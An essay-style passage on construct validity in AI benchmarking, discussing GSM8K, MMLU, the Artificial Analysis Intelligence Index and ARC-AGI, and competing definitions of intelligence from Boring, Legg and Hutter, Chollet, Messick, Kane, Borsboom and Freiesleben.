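# Construct validity problems in reading AI benchmark scores as evidence of intelligence

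## What a benchmark score is and what makes a test valid

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and readers commonly take the scores as a sign of how capable or intelligent the model is. Whether that interpretation is justified is a question of construct validity, a term from psychology. A construct is an attribute, such as intelligence or extraversion, that people can't observe directly and instead infer from behaviour. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the construct.

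Most of the benchmarks in dispute test large language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes a language model as a system that learns to predict the next word in a sequence. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until its predictions fit real text, much of it from the internet. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions.

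For decades the standard way to test such a system was to split one body of data in two, train on the first part and report accuracy on the second. That score needs little interpretation, because people use it only to infer accuracy on more data of the same kind. But models trained on internet text proved able to summarise, translate and answer exam questions, and researchers began to write separate sets of questions to find the limits of these abilities. A score on a set of maths questions is taken as a measure of mathematical ability, and that interpretation can be wrong even if the score is accurate.

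### GSM8K, part by part

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, separates four things that a score alone does not distinguish: the phenomenon researchers are interested in, the task used as a proxy for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim people make from the result. Its worked example is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). About 7,500 of the problems are for training and 1,000 for testing.

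The phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning", which is a construct. The task is to answer short word problems. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver must find how many each person gets (six). Paid writers composed the problems from scratch. Each takes two to eight steps, nearly always with the four basic operations, and Cobbe and colleagues think a bright middle-school student could solve them all.

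The metric is exact match, the percentage of items (single questions) on which the model's final number equals the number in the answer key. The working is not scored, so the solutions that Cobbe and colleagues note reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning count in full. Exact match can also mark a correct answer wrong if the answer key contains an error. One example problem in their paper describes a party of six that starts with 36 sodas. Three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, which makes 22 sodas drunk and 14 left. The official solution adds a stray 3 to the sodas drunk and arrives at 11. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors serious enough to break them.

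A metric also needs an evaluation harness, the software and settings that present items to a model and turn its output into a score. Cobbe and colleagues let their models use a calculator. Another laboratory might not, and the two would then publish different scores even if their models reasoned equally well. Bean and colleagues would prefer that the model write a mathematical expression and the scoring software calculate its value.

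If a model gets 95% of the test items right, one could conclude that it can solve grade-school word problems, that it can reason mathematically, or that it is intelligent. Each of these claims goes further beyond the 1,000 items than the one before. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but they are less comfortable extending that interpretation from maths problems to "logical reasoning".

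### MMLU, the exam collection

GSM8K is narrow by design, while MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), is broad. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%.

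In the original MMLU procedure, the harness shows the model up to five solved examples and then the question. Instead of having the model write out an answer, it compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next word and takes the most probable letter as the model's choice. Hendrycks and colleagues report that crowd workers without special training got 34.5%, and they estimate expert performance at about 89.8%. The expert figure uses the 95th percentile of real exam-takers where such data existed and educated guesses where it did not, so a statement that a model has passed "expert level" on MMLU rests partly on guesswork about the experts. A high score comes with the large claim that the model has extensive world knowledge and problem-solving ability.

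Both tests make good examples because their questions are public and researchers have had years to study them. They are now old, though, and easy for the best systems, which by 2025 had reached gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

### Reliable and still wrong

Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when someone repeats it or gives it in an equivalent form. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) ties reliability to freedom from random error. Language models introduce random error because they usually choose each word partly by chance, so they may answer the same item differently on two runs. The choice of items adds more random error. If a model can solve 90% of all GSM8K-type problems, its score on a random draw of 1,000 of them will have a standard error of about one percentage point,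 so a gap of half a point between two models means very little.

A test can be nearly free of this noise and still mislead. Suppose a girl who has just moved from Brazil to Finland takes an arithmetic test made up of word problems in Finnish, which she can barely read. She scores 20% on Monday and 20% again on Thursday, on an equivalent set of problems. The test is reliable, but a teacher who concludes that she is bad at arithmetic will be wrong. Repeating the test won't reveal the mistake, because the language gets in her way every time. NCME calls this systematic error. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model evaluation, makes the same point about AI benchmarks, which can produce the same score repeatedly while leaving out much of what they are meant to cover.

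The girl's 20% is still fairly good evidence if the teacher wants to know whether she can follow a maths lesson in Finnish. This is why Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, insisted that validity belongs to the meaning people give to scores and not to the test itself. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) set out what became a standard account of the subject, and it applies to AI with little change. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) explicitly treats GSM8K as the test instrument, mathematical reasoning as the hidden construct, and researchers' statements about the model as inferences that need support. Whether GSM8K is valid therefore depends on what its score is supposed to show.

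### Too little of the construct, or something else besides

Messick names two major threats to construct validity. One is construct underrepresentation, a test's failure to cover important parts of the construct. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues give the example of LinkedIn's puzzle games, which tell players who finish a sudoku fast enough that they are smarter than 95% of CEOs. Speed at sudoku may be related to intelligence, but it leaves most of it out. The gaps in AI benchmarks can be harder to spot. In their review, Bean and colleagues point to the AIME, an American mathematics competition that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is a poor guide to how the model would do with awkward numbers.

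The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores caused by something other than the construct. It can lower or raise scores. The Finnish word problems are an example of what Messick calls construct-irrelevant difficulty. Construct-irrelevant easiness arises when the material is familiar. His examples are a reading-comprehension passage that some pupils already know well and a music sight-reading test that uses a piece some performers have practiced.

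Contamination is the presence of test items or equivalent material in a model's training data. It can undermine a benchmark in the same way that practising the piece beforehand undermines a sight-reading test. MMLU's questions came from free web pages, which language models also train on. But prior exposure is not always a flaw. Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to measure knowledge that models acquire in training, so training on anatomy textbooks is fair preparation, while training on the test questions and their answers is not. Reworded questions and near-copies fall between these two cases, and it is much less clear how to treat them.

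Cultural content can make items harder or easier depending on where a model's training text comes from. In one MMLU law question, a salesman ignores a hermit's warning sign, drives up to the house and is injured by a buried explosive, and the model has to decide whether he can recover damages. This is a fair test of American law, but as a test of reasoning it favours models whose training text covers the American rule. MMLU also has a subject on US foreign policy.

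Sensitivity to presentation means that a change in wording, layout or answer format changes the score even though the problem stays the same. Bean, Hafner and colleagues give the example of JSON, a data format that many benchmarks require for answers. A model that is bad at producing JSON may look incapable of many tasks that it can do. This sensitivity threatens both reliability and validity. If rewording changes scores unpredictably, the test is unreliable. If one model always gains from a particular format, repeated testing in that format will give a stable score that partly measures the format.

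This assumes that one can tell what is irrelevant, which Messick warns is "tricky and contentious". He observes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas could count as a nuisance in a test of mathematical knowledge but as part of the target in a test of some broader mathematical competence. GSM8K has the same ambiguity. Cobbe and colleagues say that its main difficulty lies both in interpreting the question properly and in reasoning through the steps. Interpreting the question is noise if the test is meant to measure arithmetic, but it may well be a large part of the target if the test is meant to measure what they call "informal reasoning". Bean and colleagues recommend finding out how much each skill contributes to the score. The boundary is even vaguer when the construct is "intelligence", and philosophers disagree about what would settle it.

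### Where the evidence comes from

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research on language models, lists five sources of validity evidence. The list follows *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a rulebook that the American Educational Research Association publishes jointly with other bodies.

Evidence from content concerns whether the items sample the construct properly. It comes from surveys of how benchmark designers define their target and choose their questions, and from studies in which annotators mark items that depend on knowledge of a particular culture. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing applied to these models, also treats contamination as a problem of content. It adds that the usual remedy, using new or reformatted items, may miss the construct or introduce extraneous factors.

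Evidence from response processes concerns how the test-taker arrives at the answer. With people, researchers can ask them to think aloud. With models, they rely on audits and experiments. Audits search training data for the test questions, to check whether the model could have been trained on them. Experimenters can also train two copies of the same model, one with the leaked questions and one without, to measure how much the leak raises the score. They can also change the names and numbers in a problem and see whether the model still solves it. A model that works through the Beth problem should do just as well when there are five batches and a different baker.

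Evidence from internal structure comes from statistics on the scores themselves. An average over 57 subjects makes sense as a single quantity only if the subjects have something in common, which needs to be checked. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 in 2020, it averaged 43.9%, but its subject scores ranged from 26% in college chemistry to 69% in US foreign policy. Researchers analyze large tables of scores to measure how strongly doing well on some items or tests is associated with doing well on the rest, and to test whether one underlying dimension is enough to explain the pattern.

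The fourth source of validity evidence is how scores relate to other variables. Kearns gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and finding this is convergent evidence. But if MATH scores correlate just as closely with scores in geography trivia, there is little reason to think MATH measures mathematical skill in particular rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks. Evidence that related tests correlate more closely than unrelated ones is discriminant evidence. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) points out that few benchmarks, if any, have been properly validated, so a new one that agrees with an old one may only share its faults. The paper therefore compares groups of benchmarks, 56 in all, instead of pairs. A more direct check is to see whether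 scores predict how well models do at real work. Prediction changes what counts as irrelevant to a test. Messick notes that a heavy reading load spoils a test of subject knowledge but is legitimate in a test that predicts success in a job full of reading.

The last source is the consequences of using the scores, which for AI can be legal. Kearns quotes a provision of the European Union's AI Act under which benchmarks help decide whether a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and so counts as a systemic risk. According to Messick, a bad consequence counts against validity only when a fault in the measurement causes it. An example would be a model that is not classified as a systemic risk because it lost points for getting the answer format wrong.

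Messick asks for an argument that the available evidence supports the proposed interpretation of a score and weakens the plausible alternatives. He does not require all of these kinds of evidence for every test, but no single kind is enough. For example, a high GSM8K score is consistent with a model reasoning well, but until someone has checked the training data, it is about equally consistent with the model having been trained on the questions.

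## Why scores are read as intelligence and what would justify it

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published exam results, including a simulated bar exam on which the model scored around the top 10% of test-takers. A week later, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, in which they judged that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early, incomplete artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the breadth of human ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, credits *Sparks* with making the claim explicit.

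*Sparks* made the best-known claim of general intelligence from that period, but Bubeck and colleagues would not accept benchmark scores as evidence for it. They couldn't see what OpenAI had trained the model on, so they assumed the training data might include every existing benchmark, and they made up their own tasks. They asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, for code that draws a unicorn, and for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They admitted that this approach was subjective and informal, and they reported the model's failures in arithmetic and planning.

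### Putting a number on it

Later attempts did use scores. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, and a new group of co-authors define an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI systems against this definition using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben describes CHC as widely regarded as the best-supported framework in mental testing (*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, 2026). The theory's bottom layer consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence. The middle layer consists of broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The top layer is a single general factor, which represents the tendency of people who are good at one thing to be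 good at the rest.

Hendrycks and his co-authors tested ten broad abilities with tasks adapted from human test batteries and made each ability worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, scored a little under 60%. Neither got any points for storing new long-term memories. Because the total is a plain sum, a system that can't form long-term memories could still score 90%. A person with the same deficit would have severe amnesia, and a doctor would be unlikely to consider them 90% of the way to a healthy mind. Both models are now several generations old, but this limitation of the scoring method applies to any model.

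The score that readers meet most often today is a commercial one, the Intelligence Index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company calls it "a helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence". The index is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. In one evaluation, models change the code of real software projects and are graded on whether a maintainer would accept the change. Another consists of 1,000 very hard academic questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (max) leads with 65, against a median of 40 for comparable models (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

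It is hard to say what a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index measures. The company drops tests as models master them. In September it removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because the best models had nearly reached the maximum score (Artificial Analysis, 2026). For the fifth version of the index, launched in late October, it took a set of 70 research-level physics problems and left out the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every one of five attempts (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That version also moved 60% of the index to private test sets or held-out answers, which protects it against leaks. One component is an Elo rating, as used in chess, rather than a percentage. To fit it into the average, the company subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1700 becomes 0.6. Dropping mastered tests and rescaling ratings are sensible ways to keep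 an index useful to customers, but they leave it without a fixed unit. The essay *General capability* argues that benchmark data can often show that one model is better than another but not how much better.

The order of models also depends on what goes into the index. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported Google's Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied at 53. Four weeks later, a new version of the index put Astra at 57 and Argon at 50, at the same reasoning settings. If the index measures intelligence, either one of those comparisons was wrong by several points or the meaning of "intelligence" changed between versions.

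### What an exam shows about a person

When someone passes a medical licensing exam, a hospital concludes a great deal from their answers to a few hundred questions. The conclusion is usually sound because of facts about people that the exam doesn't check. A candidate has read a limited number of books and can't memorise a million past questions, so the easiest way to pass is to understand the medicine. Nearly every candidate can also recognise a colleague and remember this morning's ward round, so examiners don't test these abilities. And people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

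Unlike a human test-taker, a language model has processed more text than anyone could read, possibly including the exam. It may also lack abilities that examiners take for granted, as the zero for long-term memory shows. Freiesleben points out that many of the conditions that make a test valid depend partly on who takes it. Evidence that an established IQ battery such as the Wechsler scales is valid for people doesn't establish that it is valid for a model. Yet people who hear that a model is good at "reasoning" tend to assume it has the related abilities of a person who reasons well.

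Comparing a model's score with human scores can also mislead if the human group is unrepresentative. Eric Martínez found in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024) that GPT-4's reported top-10% score appeared to rely on a sitting where many candidates were retaking the exam after failing it. He placed GPT-4 below the 69th percentile when compared with a more typical sitting.

Still, models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even in apparently unrelated subjects. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations. Models may have a general capability, a little like IQ in people, or AI companies may work hard on every domain at once, for example by buying training data for each. The exam inference depends heavily on which explanation is right. A high score in maths and law is a reason to expect competence in an untested field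 if there is a general capability, but only in the domains companies have worked on if they have built competence one domain at a time.

### Three definitions of intelligence

Whether a score measures intelligence also depends on what intelligence is, and the main proposals differ enough to give the same model different verdicts.

In a 1923 magazine article called *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as "what the tests test." He meant this as a narrow starting point, to hold until further research allowed a better definition. As a permanent definition, it would rule out the question of validity, since a test can't fail to measure whatever it measures. It would also give us as many intelligences as there are tests. Astra and Argon would be equally intelligent by the September index and unequally intelligent by the October one, and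 we would have no grounds to ask which index measured intelligence better.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter went the other way in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) and defined intelligence without reference to any existing test. They collected dozens of definitions and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they wrote it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

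Here π is the agent, and μ is an environment, which can be anything a computer program could simulate that gives the agent observations and rewards, such as a maze, a card game or a stock market. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to receive there, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, a measure of its complexity. The formula multiplies the agent's expected reward in each environment by a weight that halves with every extra bit, then adds the results. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about one in a million. Each simple environment therefore counts for much more than a complicated one, but there are infinitely many complicated ones, and an agent that can handle only a few simple games misses what all the other environments would add to its score.

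The definition is general and doesn't mention people, which makes it attractive for comparing a person with a machine. However, no algorithm can compute K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this choice can decide the result. A contrived language can put a theoretically optimal agent near the bottom of the scale, or any computable agent near the top. The formula is still useful for asking what a benchmark samples. The Intelligence Index samples office work, code, science and academic questions, which are tasks that customers pay for. A good score on them is weak evidence of how a model would do across Legg and Hutter's environments.

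In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argues that performance on a task doesn't measure intelligence. He sees skill as a product of intelligence, not intelligence itself, because developers can get a system to almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Suppose two people learn a card game. One plays well after three rounds and the other after three hundred, and from then on they win equally often. A test of skill will find no difference between them, although most of us would say the first has the quicker mind. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The core of his formula is a ratio. The numerator is how hard the new task is to master given what the system has met before, and the denominator is the sum of the system's priors (the knowledge built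 into it) and its experience. A system that needs less of either to reach the same skill therefore counts as more intelligent.

By this definition, a high MMLU score is weak evidence of intelligence, because MMLU tests knowledge, as its designers intended, but doesn't measure how much training a model needed to acquire it.

### How the ARC-AGI tests have fared

Chollet built a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to go with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in enclosed shapes or to continue a line until it hits a wall. The puzzles assume only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, counting and basic geometry. Solvers start with roughly the same prior knowledge and have never seen the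 particular rule, so differences in score should mostly reflect how well they learn from a few examples.

Language models scored poorly on ARC-AGI for years. Then in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet responded that passing the test did not make o3 an AGI and that it still failed some very easy puzzles. The harder ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025. The winner of that year's contest, in which entries run offline on limited hardware, scored 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next year's winner scored 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%.

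ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. A player must explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, that the series aims to measure the gap between current AI and AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and on 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median human tester. Its successor GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100%, according to Faisal.

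Those results, including Astra's 99.9%, hold with one particular harness. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and with it Astra scored 62.7%. The harness behind the higher score also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions so that they still fit. In July, OpenAI had found that an earlier model's scores also depended on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that this model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly at 2D puzzle games after settling the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. We would hardly expect that combination in a person. Part of the explanation was that the model lost its reasoning after every move. With the two settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels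 of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

One can fairly attribute the original low scores to construct-irrelevant difficulty, like that of the girl's arithmetic test in Finnish. But then it matters how much the system around the model contributes to the higher scores. NVIDIA (2026) took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3's public games by placing it in an elaborate agent system, and concluded that system design can bring out performance the model doesn't show alone. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest entry, built on a compressed open model, that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. In the ARC-AGI-3 version, agents test hypotheses about a game in short bursts of moves and write down the rules they have confirmed or ruled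 out. Frieder found no single component that explained the result. It came from many choices about design, training and inference, which relied partly on human intelligence.

Astra learns the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need, which is a real achievement and is what Chollet's test was meant to measure. But Chollet's ratio also has experience in the denominator, and the score counts only the actions inside the game. It leaves out earlier training, which for a person would be a childhood and for Astra was a large part of the written record plus whatever practice OpenAI gave it. A reader can therefore accept the 99.9% score and still not know how efficient the model is under Chollet's definition. Evolution seems to have given people a great deal of prior training too, but nobody knows how to put the two kinds of training on one scale.

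### What a score has to show

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what justifies saying that a test measures an attribute. Freiesleben compares three accounts from that debate for use on language models.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) because many attributes, such as anxiety and intelligence, have no gold standard to check a test against. They proposed relying instead on a nomological network, a set of law-like relations that connect the construct to other constructs and to observations. The network gives the construct its meaning, and a test is valid to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts. Anyone claiming that ARC-AGI-3 measures intelligence in Chollet's sense would therefore first have to commit to predictions, for example that models with higher scores should need fewer examples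 to learn an unfamiliar file format and should do better on other tests of learning from experience.

One result already counts against that last prediction. Epoch AI has models play a long strategic board game repeatedly to see whether they improve. As of August 2026, they played reasonably well from the start but improved little or not at all with repetition. Epoch wrote this three weeks before ARC Prize published Astra's results, so newer models may do better. If they don't, then either one of the tests is a poor measure of learning on the fly, or learning the rules of a small game and getting better at a big one are different abilities.

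Messick asks instead for an argument that supports a particular interpretation and use. Michael Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), lays that argument out as a chain of inferences, each of which needs support. Take the claim that Claude Fable 5.2 is more intelligent than Gemini 4 Neon because it scores 65 to Neon's 61. The first inference is scoring, which requires the graders to mark good work as good. The second is generalisation, which requires that the models would get similar scores on other tasks of the same kind. The component with the Elo rating, which makes up 15% of the index, has 91 tasks from only four business scenarios, and Artificial Analysis runs each task once. The third is extrapolation from tasks of this kind to intelligence. The index is mostly text and entirely in English, so this step needs a reason to think that what the index leaves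 out doesn't matter. Any decision based on the score, such as choosing a supplier, also needs to be justified.

On this account, the modest claim that Fable 5.2 does somewhat better than Neon on a set of hard office, coding and science tasks is easy to support, because it needs only the early steps of the argument. Calling a model "intelligent" depends almost entirely on extrapolation, and Artificial Analysis gives little support for that step. The company says that its index has limitations and may not apply directly to every use.

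Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden thought that validity theory had become far too complicated. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004) they set two conditions for a valid test. The attribute it measures has to exist, and differences in the attribute have to cause differences in scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature is real and makes the mercury rise. A correlation between scores and the attribute isn't enough. Shoe size correlates well with reading ability among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it doesn't measure reading ability.

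For AI, the causal conditions require that models have something that deserves the name intelligence, that they have it to different degrees, and that more of it produces higher scores. A general factor in the scores would not be enough to meet these conditions. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern from a single capacity that produces it, and several theories in psychology accept the pattern while denying the capacity. The ARC-AGI-3 results raise another problem. GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%, and a difference in the model's intelligence can't explain the gap because the model was the same. Intelligence could be attributed to the model and harness together, but then the score would not measure the intelligence of GPT-6 Astra, although most readers will assume it does.

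### Freiesleben's case for the network

Freiesleben argues that Cronbach and Meehl offer the best foundation for research on language models. He considers the causal account too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, as opposed to showing behaviour that looks like reasoning. Researchers studying the inner workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing that corresponds to reasoning as a whole. A strict follower of Borsboom could conclude that nobody should speak of measuring such abilities in models. Freiesleben finds that too restrictive, because the vocabulary helps people describe and predict what models do whether or not the attribute exists.

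Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane explain how to defend an interpretation but give little help in saying what the construct is, which has to come first for a contested construct like reasoning. Kane accepted that theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network. Critics say that psychology has never built networks rich enough to define a construct. Freiesleben answers that part of the reason is practical, since researchers can't make the same few hundred volunteers take fifty tests, whereas they can give a language model as many as they like.

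He proposes starting with the network rather than a benchmark. For reasoning, researchers would use CHC theory to list the tasks that make it up, such as continuing sequences, solving syllogisms and planning, and to say how reasoning should relate to other abilities. They would then build a benchmark for each task and check, for example, whether two independent tests of sequence continuation agree. They would also check whether scores predict performance in use. If a company picks a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score, the score should predict how well the model fills them in. The reasoning score would be a weighted average over the tasks. Finally, researchers would compare the correlations in the data with those in the theory. In his worked example, reasoning should correlate with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

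By this standard, the CHC-based AGI score of Hendrycks and his co-authors is only half of a CHC test, because it uses the theory's list of abilities but leaves out the relations between them. Under CHC theory, reasoning and working memory should rise and fall together, but Freiesleben cites their paper among the studies suggesting that language models can combine very strong reasoning with very weak working memory.

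Freiesleben acknowledges the objection that CHC is a theory of humans, but argues that a mature theory is a better starting point than none and that a human theory keeps technical terms close to their ordinary meanings. Researchers can revise the network later if models turn out to be built differently.

The relations between abilities in CHC theory come from differences between people. For example, the theory links reasoning to working memory because, in a large population, people who are better at one tend to be better at the other. Language models, however, are successive products from a handful of companies. As Krakauer notes, later models beat earlier ones at almost everything, they train on overlapping text, and their makers optimise for known benchmarks. Almost any two abilities will correlate in such a population, so a correlation between reasoning and working memory would be weak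 support for the theory. A correlation between reasoning and emotional intelligence may only mean that newer models are better at both.

Researchers also can't tell from a mismatch alone whether the benchmark is bad or the theory is wrong about models. Freiesleben says they should often suspect the benchmark first, because the field is still learning to build benchmarks. That is reasonable for current benchmarks, but as a general rule it protects a theory of human minds from the first large body of evidence about minds of another kind, if that is what models are. If researchers instead revise the theory whenever the data disagree with it, each revision changes what "reasoning" means, as Freiesleben accepts. After enough revisions, a model could have excellent reasoning in a sense that no longer supports any of the expectations people have when they hear the word.

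The network therefore seems more useful for refuting claims than for establishing them. If two reasoning tests give conflicting results, or their scores fail to predict performance at jobs that need reasoning, the claim that they measure reasoning is hard to defend on any of the three accounts. Passing these checks is weaker evidence, since different causes could produce the same correlations. Freiesleben concedes this to Borsboom and claims only that agreement between theory and data partly justifies using human terms.

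### Can any dataset be general?

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for a test of general ability at all. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues argue this in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, and finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues compare this museum to ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. Each is a finite collection that particular people put together from what was at hand, yet researchers treated progress on them as progress towards general vision or general language understanding. Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks to support claims about specific tasks in specific settings.

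No exam contains everything, and a driving test that covers a few streets can justify letting people drive on others because the examiner knows roughly what streets are like. Defenders of general tests can't rely on the same reasoning, because there is no agreed list of all cognitive tasks from which to draw a fair sample. Legg and Hutter define a weighted population, but nobody builds benchmarks by sampling from it. Raji and colleagues are therefore right that a broad collection of tasks isn't necessarily a general one. Their argument doesn't show that broad collections are useless. Success at law, physics, programming and unfamiliar games is better evidence of a model's generality than success at labelling photographs alone, even if nobody can say how much better.

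Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a new book on benchmarks, defends them while accepting most of the criticisms. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he agrees that benchmarks have narrow goals, can be gamed and transfer poorly to the real world. Yet they have driven the field. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adopts Hardt's term for their role, the "iron rule" of machine learning, under which a new method has to beat the best previous score to be taken seriously. The rule could be harsh. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the first speech-recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed in 1987 that the most advanced AI of the day could not beat supposedly dumb statistical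 methods, and this result helped bring on a long slump in funding.

Hardt argues that flawed tests worked because model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though scores do not. The order of popular models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, largely agrees with their order on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a deliberately noisy dataset that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. A field can make steady progress this way because choosing between two methods only requires knowing which is better.

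This defence supports the claim that one model is better than another, but not a claim about how intelligent either of them is. Hardt also thinks that two of the conditions behind it no longer hold. In the ImageNet period, everyone trained on the same data. Now each company trains on its own undisclosed mixture, and a worse model may score higher because it had more training for the test. His remedy is to give every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. The comparison then measures what a model can do after a fixed amount of extra training instead of what it can do now, so it comes closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than an ordinary benchmark does.

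Developers now also rank models on many tasks at once. Combining several rankings into one is a problem from voting theory, and it has no perfect solution. The more varied the tasks, the more sensitive the combined ranking is to things that shouldn't matter. On some popular benchmarks, adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. Adding models doesn't change the order of the others in an average of fixed scores like the Intelligence Index, but that order still depends on how the evaluations are weighted. When Artificial Analysis launched the current version, Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall while leading on three of the nine evaluations, and five other models shared the lead on the remaining six. A company that cared mainly about scientific research could have chosen weights that put GPT-6 Astra first from the same results.

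Hardt's last worry is that models are surpassing the people who grade them. Developers increasingly use other models as judges, and these tend to favour their own output. Statisticians can correct for this bias with a small number of human judgements. But once the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would. Artificial Analysis limits favouritism by using judges from three rival companies. For the pass-or-fail checks in its business scenarios, the judges are Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all older than the models at the top of the index.

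## Surveys of how benchmarks are built

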